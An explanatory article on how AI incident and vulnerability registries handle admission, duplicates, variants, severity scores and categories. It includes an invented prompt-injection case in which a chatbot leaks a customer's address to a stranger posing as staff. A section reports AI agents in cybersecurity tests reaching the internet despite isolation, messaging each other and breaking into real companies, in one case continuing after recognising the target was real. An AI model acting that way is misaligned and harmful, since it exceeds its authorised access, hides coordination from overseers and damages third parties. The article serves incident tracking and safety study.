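# How AI incident and flaw registries handle duplicates, rejected entries, disputed severity and categories

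## What do AI incident and flaw registries record?

AI incident and flaw registries are public lists of what has gone wrong, or could go wrong, with artificial intelligence systems. Each entry has an identifier so that engineers, journalists and regulators can be sure they are discussing the same failure. Incident registries list harmful events, such as a robotaxi driving into a flooded road or a lawyer filing a brief that cites cases a chatbot made up. Flaw registries list defects in the systems themselves, including ones that have not yet hurt anyone.

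Flaw registries are older than incident registries. Security engineers have kept a shared list of software vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), since 1999, and the AI registries borrowed from it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) name CVE as one of the models for the AI Incident Database, citing Sean McGregor's 2021 paper presenting the project. They admire CVE's "canonical" identifier, a single agreed name for each problem.

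A *report* is a source that describes an event or a flaw, such as a news article, a court filing or a researcher's write-up. A *record* is the registry's own entry, with its own number and summary, and is supported by one or more reports. According to Paeth and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incident records in 2024, based on more than 3,000 reports, or roughly four reports per record.

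### Registries of harmful events

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit. Anyone can submit a report. Editors decide what it describes and write the record, and they also look for material themselves. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how, after seeing a few stories about faked election videos in Kosovo, he worked backwards through the local press and added a cluster of older cases. The newest entry in mid-November 2026 was Incident 1828, up from 1618 at the end of July. There may be fewer live records than that, because editors retire an identifier when two records turn out to describe the same event.

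The database's current rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an *incident* as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors record public allegations and do not rule on whether they are true. The guide calls a risk of harm that has not yet become an event an *issue*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls much the same thing a *hazard*. Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the preferred term and planned to adopt it in the AIID, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

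The OECD's own registry, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, works very differently and draws its entries from the news. An OECD expert group started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". Software then generates a summary, labels and a reason for classifying the event as an incident or a hazard.

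Around 10 November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries, about ten times the AIID's total. These include hazards as well as incidents, so the larger total doesn't show that the OECD has found ten times as much harm. One incident from that week was Anthropic's Claude deleting a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor recovered. The hazards added in the same few days included a forecast of job losses in Germany over the next 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a US ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

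The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) is a smaller independent project with a similar scope. Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started it in 2019. It also draws on public reporting and, as its name suggests, can include disputes about a system as well as harmful events.

### Registries of flaws

A *flaw* is any property of an AI system that can lead to unwanted effects. It need not involve security. For example, a language model that links certain jobs to men has a flaw, though no attacker is involved. A *vulnerability* is narrower. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define it as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (to read data they shouldn't, change it, or put the system out of action). The definition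 also covers conditions that allow someone to break a security policy. A *weakness* is the general type of mistake. Failing to check a user's permissions is a weakness, and the missing check in one version of one product is a vulnerability.

CVE records vulnerabilities in all kinds of software and hardware, including AI. The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, maintains it with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Entries come from MITRE and from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations authorised to assign identifiers within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers of the affected products. Others are open-source projects, research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties.

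CVE is also far larger. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 330,239 CVE records, 48,164 of them from 2025, and classed 2,130 of that year's records as AI-related. The US National Vulnerability Database logged another 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. Together those figures put the total near 375,000 by late July. AI is part of the reason for the growth. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) dates a large jump in new vulnerability reports to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Reporting practices also affect the total. After the Linux project became a CNA in 2024, it began assigning identifiers to thousands of routine bug fixes.

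The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers AI flaws, whether or not they concern security. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, another US nonprofit, runs it, and CVE inspired this project too. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a 2026 rebuild that narrowed the registry to general-purpose AI: language models, the tools around them, and the applications and agents built with them. Much of the new material comes from existing CVE records and from automated test tools such as garak, which sends batches of hostile prompts to a model. Outside researchers and companies also contribute some.

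By March 2026, report numbers for the year in AVID's *Database* had reached 709. The database also held 33 older reports and listed 39 vulnerabilities. AVID uses "report" for a numbered record of one concrete occurrence and "vulnerability" for a recurring failure, such as a security hole or gender bias in a language model. AVID's maintainers are adding no new vulnerabilities for now because, according to Majumdar, the field has yet to agree on what an AI vulnerability is.

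### How the security systems divide the work

A CVE record is fairly thin. It has an identifier, a short description, the affected product and some references. Three other systems supply the rest:

- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), another MITRE project, is a catalogue of weakness types, each with a number. It classifies the vulnerability.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which an international association of security response teams maintains, turns a set of ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10.
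- The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is where the US standards agency, NIST, republishes CVE records and adds data to them.

NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the last part. An analyst reads the record's references and searches the web for more, using public material only. The analyst then picks a CWE number from a shortened version of the catalogue, rates the vulnerability under CVSS if nobody has already done so, and lists the affected products in a form that other software can match against a company's inventory. A second person checks the result before NIST publishes it. NIST no longer aims to do this for every vulnerability. It concentrates on those that attackers are known to be exploiting and those in software that the federal government uses or that is classed as critical under a 2021 executive order. For the rest, a reader may have only the score and category that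 the CNA supplied, if it supplied any.

Incident registries do not divide the work this way. AIID editors number, describe and tag an event in a single record, and outside groups can then apply their own classification schemes to it.

### One chatbot, several records

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support chatbot on software from a supplier that sells to many other shops. The software can look up orders in the customer database. On 3 March a stranger opens the chat, claims to be a member of staff running a test, and asks for the latest order under a certain e-mail address. The chatbot prints another customer's name, home address and phone number. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction.

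The stranger posts a screenshot, the customer sees it, and a newspaper runs the story on 5 March. A second newspaper reports the shop's apology on 6 March. On 12 March a researcher publishes a technical note that describes the leak and shows the same trick working on version 4.2 of the supplier's software. According to the note, the leak happened because the software never checks whether the person in the chat has any right to the record.

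| Item | Content in the chatbot case |
|---|---|
| Reports | Two newspaper stories (5 and 6 March) and the researcher's note (12 March) |
| AIID record | "Online Shop's Support Chatbot Reportedly Disclosed Customer's Home Address to Stranger"; incident date 3 March; developer: the supplier; deployer: the shop; harmed party: the customer; system: the chat software |
| OECD record | A machine-written summary with the label "incident", based on the newspaper stories |
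| CVE record | An identifier and a description: version 4.2 of the chat software lets a remote user read other customers' records by means of crafted messages |
| CWE type | CWE-1427 (improper neutralization of input used for LLM prompting) or CWE-862 (missing authorization) |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 5.3 (medium) or 7.5 (high) |

The three reports lead to one AIID incident record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file each source as a report before creating or updating the incident it supports. A later source about the same event normally joins the existing record. Editors date the incident to the leak, because they use a newspaper's publication date only as a last resort. If the researcher had found the hole on a private test copy, with no customer affected, editors would probably have filed the note as an issue. The OECD's monitor would probably group the two newspaper stories as one event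 and miss the researcher's note, because it collects from news outlets. In a similar real case, AIID Incident 1510, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts.

To record the flaw, the researcher requests a CVE identifier. If the supplier is a CNA, it gets the first chance to assign one. The resulting record would describe the affected product and versions. It need not mention the shop or the customer, and a thousand leaks through the same flaw would still count as one vulnerability. Some real CVE records cover prompt injection. For example, Vulners, a site that aggregates vulnerability data, lists CVE-2026-12045, which has a score of 9.4. The vulnerability lets an attacker who can influence the input to the AI assistant in the database tool pgAdmin 4 bypass its read-only restriction.

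The two scores in the table differ because of one disputed rating, the loss of confidentiality. Under CVSS 3.1, the attacker in the chatbot case works over the network and needs no account, special conditions or help from the victim. The attack doesn't alter data or crash anything. A rater who considers only the one leaked record might rate the confidentiality loss low, which gives 5.3. Another might rate it high, which gives 7.5, because anyone could repeat the attack for every customer in the database. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB* (2026), which compares NIST's ratings with those of one CNA, shows the same disagreement over CVE-2026-1597. The CNA rated the confidentiality loss low, and NIST rated it high because the record listed no limiting factors.

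People have to make decisions before any of these records can exist, and this case makes nearly all of them difficult, including whether to admit it at all. An AIID editor has to judge whether the leak was a harm and whether the chatbot had a real part in it. A CNA has to judge whether software has a vulnerability if it accepts a stranger's claims, or is only behaving as language models tend to.

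Registries must also decide whether a report describes something new. If the same software leaks a record at a second shop in April, the AIID could treat that as a separate incident or as a *variant*, its term for a distinct incident involving the same system and similar causes and harms. CVE would not count the April leak as a new vulnerability, but it might count two vulnerabilities in the researcher's note if the supplier could fix the missing permission check separately from the flaw that lets people trick the chatbot.

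The supplier could then blame the shop's setup of the software and ask for the CVE record to be removed, or the shop could say the screenshot is fake.

The severity of a leaked address depends partly on whose address it is. For a customer hiding from a violent former partner, the leak could be more serious than its CVSS base score of 7.5, which doesn't account for who the customer is. The category is also open to dispute. A security team might file the case under prompt injection or missing authorization, while a privacy regulator might use neither.

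## When does a harmful event count as an AI incident?

The shop's chatbot leak would be a fairly easy case for the AI Incident Database. An editor who has to decide whether to admit an event works through five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in the October 2026 guide:

1. Is there a specific event, either a single occurrence or a traceable series?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system played a part, even if nobody knows which model it was?
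3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, that went beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The leak meets all five criteria. It has a date and a victim, the chatbot itself printed the address, and two newspapers and a researcher describe what happened.

Editors answer the third question with a but-for test, which lawyers also use to decide causation. They exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. If a thief had copied the shop's customer database using a stolen password, the same address might have leaked, but the chatbot would have had nothing to do with it. Atherton and McGregor give a similar example, in which a company's AI programme exposes employees' data that the company wanted for AI. Ordinary faults in access control caused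 the exposure, not an AI system.

A harmful event can count as an AI incident even if the system wasn't the main cause and its developer did nothing wrong. The system's failure to detect something can be enough.

Under the guide, an event is a near harm if the system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. It usually isn't one if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is part of the system. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Incident 8 in the database, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights.

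The safeguard rule probably means editors don't have to record every time a machine stopped itself as intended. But it excludes cases that engineers elsewhere would want to know about, such as a safeguard that only just worked the first time it was needed. It also isn't always obvious which safeguards count as built in. Under the guide, human operators and an organisation's workflows can be part of an AI system, so a safety driver who grabs the wheel of a robotaxi could count as part of the system or as an outside factor.

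### What editors leave out

Atherton and McGregor list several kinds of material that editors should presume are not incidents:

- forecasts, thought experiments and general criticism of a product
- benchmark failures, errors and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) that stay inside testing or a private draft
- proof-of-concept attacks that harm nobody
- routine outages and slow service
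- stories in which AI is only a funding goal, the destination for some data or a company's line of business
- aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events

An editor can set any of these presumptions aside if the source documents a concrete event that passes the causation and harm tests.

The presumption against aggregate claims affects some of the largest alleged harms. A study might find that a recommendation algorithm spread misinformation across a whole country without identifying anyone who was harmed. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed such society-wide harms, although they were perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The 2026 guide seems stricter, because it treats an aggregate study as an issue rather than an incident if the study reports a pattern without identifying particular cases. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which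 officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, should still count as an incident, because the families and decisions were identifiable.

Until 2022 the database had no separate category for issues, so it accepted only reports that described incidents. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) report in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after its launch, the database had more than 300 incidents, and a backlog of reports that didn't qualify had built up in the review queue. McGregor and colleagues gave three examples when they announced the new category on the database's blog. One was a news story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor", which had not yet harmed anyone. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships but described no specific case. The third described research showing that small changes to street signs could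 fool image-recognition software, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

Some reports were worth keeping but very hard to classify. The database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, and editors were holding them back until someone documented a misidentification. McGregor and colleagues considered treating the system's existence as a harm to privacy and freedom from discrimination instead. But Palestinians might say that the human staff at the checkpoints would impose the same harms without the cameras, so the event could fail the but-for test. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database without settling whether the system had caused the harm.

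McGregor and colleagues took the idea of two tiers from computer security and aviation. CVE lists a vulnerability whether or not anyone has exploited it. US aviation rules separate accidents, which operators must always report, from less serious incidents, which they usually report voluntarily. McGregor and colleagues also expected regulators to start requiring companies to disclose AI incidents. If some countries penalised failure to disclose, a lower tier would let a company disclose an event before it was classified.

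### How the OECD, AIAAIC and the EU draw the line

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which distinguish actual from potential harm. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD therefore classes near misses as hazards, while the AIID files them as incidents, so adding the two registries' incident counts combines different kinds of events.

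The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" in Article 3. Perset and Aranda aligned the OECD's definition of a serious incident with a draft of the Act. The final definitions are similar but not identical.

| Term | What must have happened | Does a near miss count? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Yes |
| OECD incident | Actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment | No, it is a hazard |
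| OECD serious incident | A death, or a serious form of the harms above; disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible | No, it can be a serious hazard |
| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | Yes |
| EU serious incident | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | No |

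The OECD's definition of a serious incident requires a serious violation of rights, whereas the EU AI Act's covers any infringement of the relevant obligations. A hiring tool that unlawfully screened out a few disabled applicants might therefore meet the EU's definition but not the OECD's.

The OECD's broad definition of an ordinary incident includes psychological harm, damage to a person's reputation and financial loss. It can also apply before anyone releases a system, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected material. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide how much of this to cover.

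Software applies the OECD's definitions to the news. According to the OECD, a small language model first discards events that look unrelated, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If an event was first classed as an incident but the models label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard. The label can therefore depend on how a few journalists framed the story. The system examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps between 10 and 30 of them (the OECD gives both figures).

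AIAAIC has a wider scope, covering public disputes as well as algorithms and automation that many people wouldn't call AI. It could include an argument over the checkpoint cameras even without a documented misidentification.

The EU's definition has legal consequences that the others lack. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 73 of the Act requires providers of those systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Article 55 separately requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. That requirement has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

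*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no operational criteria existed for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination.

### False citations, deepfakes and lockouts

If a chatbot invents a legal precedent and the lawyer who asked for it notices before using the draft, AIID editors would normally treat the mistake as a product error or an issue. It becomes an incident when the lawyer files the draft in court, and it is dated to the day of filing. The judge and the other side then have to spend time on the invented precedent. Correcting the filing later doesn't change the classification, since Atherton and McGregor count even a corrected filing as possible harm.

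This fits a little awkwardly with the rule on near harms. Atherton and McGregor count it as a near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who is using a cloned voice. A colleague who spots the false citation an hour before the court's deadline seems to do much the same thing. One way to reconcile the two cases is to treat the law firm's own checks as a safeguard built into the system, whereas the bank employee has no connection with the scammer's software.

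Deepfakes raise a different problem because the tool may have worked as intended. The AIID still includes deliberate misuse, and the OECD's definition covers it as a form of "use". The classification depends on whether someone used the fake. A deceptive image made as a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue, whereas a false video of a candidate that circulates and prompts an official complaint is an incident. Clearly labelled satire and political memes that are only offensive are normally excluded.

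The but-for test can be awkward to apply to voice-cloning fraud, because a fraudster without the tool might have hired a mimic and still taken somebody's money. But the test is whether this specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way, and few fraudsters could find someone to imitate each victim's daughter. Proving that a video is AI-generated at all is harder. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state it as fact.

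A server outage that keeps a thousand people from logging in to a chatbot is not an AIID incident unless it does harm, such as interrupting emergency care or causing a material financial loss. Thousands of complaints show that an outage was widespread, but they don't establish that it harmed anyone. An unjustified account suspension can qualify as harm, so it could be an incident if an AI moderation system wrongly bans even one person.

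### AI agents that left their tests

A benchmark failure is not normally an AI incident if it stays inside testing. This presumption does not cover the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in July 2026, in which models attempting cybersecurity benchmarks broke into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what its models did while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had previously solved. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through an internal service for installing software, where they also left messages for one another. They then looked elsewhere for answers to the tasks. From 10 July, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown security holes to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.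 They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that reached the systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

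In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a third party's system after disabling its intended target and trying and failing to abandon the task.

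AI Incident Database (AIID) editors admitted the OpenAI case as *Incident 1604*, with both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties. Anthropic's first three cases became Incidents 1627, 1628 and 1629, which appear on AIID's *AI agent system developers* page. These cases clearly pass the five questions because they involve specific events and identifiable models, and under the guide, actual unauthorised access is enough to turn a security weakness into an incident.

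Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that people had set up the test badly and the model had mostly done what they asked. That distinction is important for deciding what to fix, but it doesn't affect admission, because the but-for test doesn't require the AI system to be the only or main cause.

The OECD's monitor separately reached the same result. In *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), its software labelled the event an "incident" because a malfunction during testing had led directly to a cyberattack on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

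The OpenAI case would have been much harder to classify if it had ended earlier. According to OpenAI, an agent first got unintended internet access on 26 May, and by 4 July the agents' activity had knocked out the internal software service. If OpenAI had detected the activity through its monitoring and shut the agents down at that point, no other company's systems would have been harmed, and the monitoring would have looked like a built-in safeguard. Editors might not have heard of the episode, but if they had, they would probably have filed it as an issue on a strict reading.

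The AI Incident Database's editors may not read the rule that strictly, though. They also list Incident 1803, in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised the company's own chip-design server during an evaluation, and they name OpenAI as a harmed party. This suggests that a failure can count as an incident even if it doesn't affect another company.

For the EU, the first question is whether the AI Act applies to these tests. Lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, and some argue that its research exemption covers such testing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal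 investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Even if the Act does apply, the break-ins don't clearly meet its definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face probably isn't critical infrastructure. The companies would probably have to decide whether stolen credentials and data count as serious harm to property.

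### How low should the threshold be?

One argument for a low threshold is that it gives early warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on a theory of industrial accidents, according to which severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems. The paper adds that new abilities can appear after a model's release and cause kinds of incident that nobody had planned for. If so, minor failures are worth recording because they can reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix.

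The OpenAI case supports this only in part. OpenAI says an internal team saw both the improvised message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was. People can also overlook serious warnings in a public registry if its threshold is so low that those warnings sit among long-range forecasts and lobbying stories, as they do among the OECD's hazards.

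A low threshold might also bring in harms that otherwise go unseen. Atherton and McGregor warn that the AIID probably underrepresents harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration. Many of those cases, such as a wrongly refused benefit, would be small on their own, and a registry that admitted only severe harm would exclude them.

This argument is sound for harms that someone has reported, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's earliest break-in dates from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had detected anything. No threshold would have put those events in a public registry before Anthropic searched its own logs. Finding more of them depends on companies having a duty to look, or at least a reason to disclose what they find.

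The main practical argument for a high threshold is that it saves editors' time. Each new incident has to be indexed, then investigated and classified, as McGregor and colleagues point out. As of 2024, outside researchers and editors had applied the two main classification schemes to only 214 and 188 of the AIID's roughly 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. Some of that gap was deliberate, since the designers of the larger scheme meant it partly as an illustration.

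Editors can save time without rejecting harmful events by filing a risk as an issue or grouping a repeat of a known incident as a variant. The OECD goes further and uses software to do the sorting, but the resulting labels depend on press coverage in ways that a human editor might catch.

The other reason to set a high threshold is to make data comparable across registries. Two registries are more likely to agree on the number of deaths than on the number of damaged reputations. Paeth and colleagues cite work by Hoffman and Frase, who designed one of the AIID's classification schemes, on how hard it is to assess intangible harm and to measure it consistently across reporting efforts.

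Even a strict definition doesn't produce comparable figures if most of the events that meet it never reach the registry. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates unless they also measure how much people use each system and account for gaps in coverage. US aviation accident figures are comparable partly because operators have to report every accident. The case for a high threshold is therefore strongest for compulsory schemes such as the EU's, where each report also takes a company time and may expose it to penalties.

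A voluntary archive built mostly from press reports has less to gain from a higher severity threshold, so the AIID's requirement of real but not necessarily severe harm seems reasonable. Its rule on built-in safeguards is harder to defend now that some of the most informative near misses happen in AI companies' own tests, where the safeguard that stops an agent usually belongs to the company running the test.

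## When do several reports describe one AI incident?

Once editors decide that a harmful event belongs in the AIID, they must check whether it is already there. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said 54 workers needed treatment, and another said 24 went to hospital. Both were right, because the other 30 were treated at the scene. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) uses the two stories as an example of separate reports that support a single record.

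Atherton and McGregor call this the many-to-one rule. It covers later lawsuits and regulators' fines as well as further news stories. Before creating a record, editors search the database for the companies, systems, places, court cases and distinctive phrases in the source. An editor who still can't tell whether the incident is already recorded keeps the report and asks for a review.

Editors consider the possibilities in a fixed order. The table applies them to the invented chatbot leak:

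| What the new source describes | What editors do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The event already on record | Attach the source as another report | A regulator fines the shop over the 3 March leak |
| A distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms | Consider a variant | A week later, the shop's chatbot gives another stranger a different customer's address |
| An event that differs in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm | Create a new incident, and link it to the old one if that is useful | The supplier's software, running at a bank, cancels a customer's card |
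| No qualifying event | File an issue or leave the source out | A researcher finds the same hole in version 4.3 on a test copy |

### What makes an event a variant

An event is a variant of a recorded incident if it involves the same AI system and has substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor and colleagues introduced the category in 2022 to save editors work. They imagined that every mistake by the facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints became public. Each misidentified Palestinian would have suffered a separate harm, but the same system would have failed in the same way each time, and editors who indexed every case by hand would soon fall behind. Under the proposal, the earliest case gets a full record and the later ones are listed under it as variants.

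McGregor and colleagues also proposed identifying each variant by the database's name, the incident's number and the variant's own number. Someone could then cite a particular misidentification, while all of the system's misidentifications would share one incident number.

Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create a new incident even when all three conditions hold, if recording the event as a variant would obscure distinct actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. This could apply to the chatbot leak at a second shop, where a different company put its customers at risk and a different regulator might respond. Editors explain each exception in a note.

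If nobody knows which system one of the events involved, or if the mechanisms differ, Atherton and McGregor prefer to link the two records as *related incidents*. These events might share an actor, a campaign, a lawsuit or a response, but the link doesn't imply that they had the same cause.

For Anthropic's recent break-ins, editors filed the four test runs that attacked the same company under one record. They gave each of the other two cases its own record, and could hardly have filed them as variants, because each involved a different model.

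The conditions are harder to apply when nobody outside the company knows what went wrong. Paeth and colleagues compare two Tesla records. In Incident 434, a car allegedly in self-driving mode braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. In Incident 145, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Those causes are clearly different, but many crash reports don't give a cause, and without one an editor can't tell a repeat of an old fault from a new one. Some sources don't separate the crashes. Incident 711, for example, covers a US regulator's investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

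### Campaigns and their parts

A coordinated campaign can count as a single incident if a source presents it as one bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Editors usually prefer to record separate incidents when sources independently document different victims, dates, countries or mechanisms.

Under the October 2026 guide, a campaign and one of its parts can also each have a record. Atherton and McGregor require the part to be independently documented and to have something that makes it useful to find by itself, such as its own date, victim, location or consequence. One report can support both records, which editors link as related incidents. Editors shouldn't create a record for every post, image or transaction in a campaign.

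The database was already doing something like this in 2024. Incident 602 covers Russia's use of AI in disinformation meant to erode Western support for Ukraine, while Incident 755 covers one deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. According to Paeth and colleagues, the deepfake received enough coverage to support its own record. More often, journalists cover individual fakes within a story about the whole operation and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them.

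The campaign rule makes events easier to find but harder to count. If a deepfake has its own record and also belongs to a campaign with a record, a researcher who counts both records counts the deepfake twice. Researchers can't rely on the related-incident link to find the overlap, because editors also use it for events that merely share a company or a lawsuit.

### Incidents without clear edges

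Paeth and colleagues searched the database's 750 or more incidents for cases that were hard to handle with its methods. In some, the harm had no clear start or end. In others, a system failed many times in much the same way, or harm spread over a whole population without an obvious individual victim.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Incident 101, shows how much can depend on where an incident is taken to begin and end. False accusations of fraud left families with severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm began to affect decisions, or when the harm to a family ended.

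The AIID has one record for the whole Dutch benefits scandal. Separate records for each family, thousands in all, would show how many families the system hurt, and each could have its own dates. But in 2024 they would have outnumbered all the other records in the database, so most charts of AI incidents would have mainly shown Dutch benefits decisions. Editors would also have needed a public source for every family, and families no journalist had interviewed would still have been missing. With a single record, however, the scandal counts the same in the total as one wrongly suspended account.

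Treating the families' cases as variants is a middle course, since they share a system, a cause and a type of harm. The campaign rule might offer another, with one record for the scandal and a separate one for a family whose case led to, for example, an important court ruling. Neither would give a reliable count of the families, and the reports are a better source for that number than a count of records.

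Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date a long episode by the day harm first occurred, such as the day of the earliest documented discriminatory decision. This rule doesn't set an end date, so a chart that uses incident dates shows a scandal that lasted for years only in the year the harm began.

Incident 348 is harder to divide into separate incidents. YouTube's recommendation algorithm reportedly showed a disproportionate amount of content about election fraud to the users who most doubted the election's legitimacy. It isn't clear that any one viewer was harmed, so the whole episode may be the smallest unit to count.

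Records can therefore differ greatly in how many instances of harm they cover. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. They used a language model to identify matching records and estimate how many instances of harm each one described. This produced two records for 2024, with an estimated total of two instances, and 12 records for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two records, one about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Six of the 12 records for 2025 described individual people.

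### How software groups the news

The OECD's monitor receives groups of articles from Event Registry, which can overlap with existing entries. To check, the OECD's software converts each group's summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the ten existing entries with the most similar lists. It then uses a language model to decide whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, the event becomes a new entry.

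The OECD's software collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This is a serious limitation for AI incidents, because a lawsuit, recall or official finding often comes months later. AIID editors would add a story about any of these to the old record. The OECD's software also writes an entry's summary when it first adds the entry, so it may have to match a story about a court case with a summary of the original accident.

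The OECD's account of the method gives no error rate for grouping, but the OECD did publish test figures for the system it used before November 2024. According to its *Event Registry data*, 89% of the items the system flagged were AI incidents, and the system found 90% of the incidents in the test set. These figures measure how well the system recognised an incident in a sentence, so they don't show how often it listed the same incident more than once.

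The search by Mengesha and colleagues gives a better idea of how much repetition there can be. They ran the same query about chatbots and self-harm on the OECD's monitor, limited to US cases, and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, which describe a pattern instead of one event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

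Some of the 77 entries were composite narratives, so it doesn't follow that 74 were duplicates. Deaths that lead to lawsuits probably attract more repeat coverage than most AI incidents. Still, a researcher who used the raw counts to answer this question would have been badly wrong.

Combining registries adds more duplicates, because the same event can have an entry in each. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor and treats each entry as one observation, so an event listed in all three could count three times unless someone removes the repeats.

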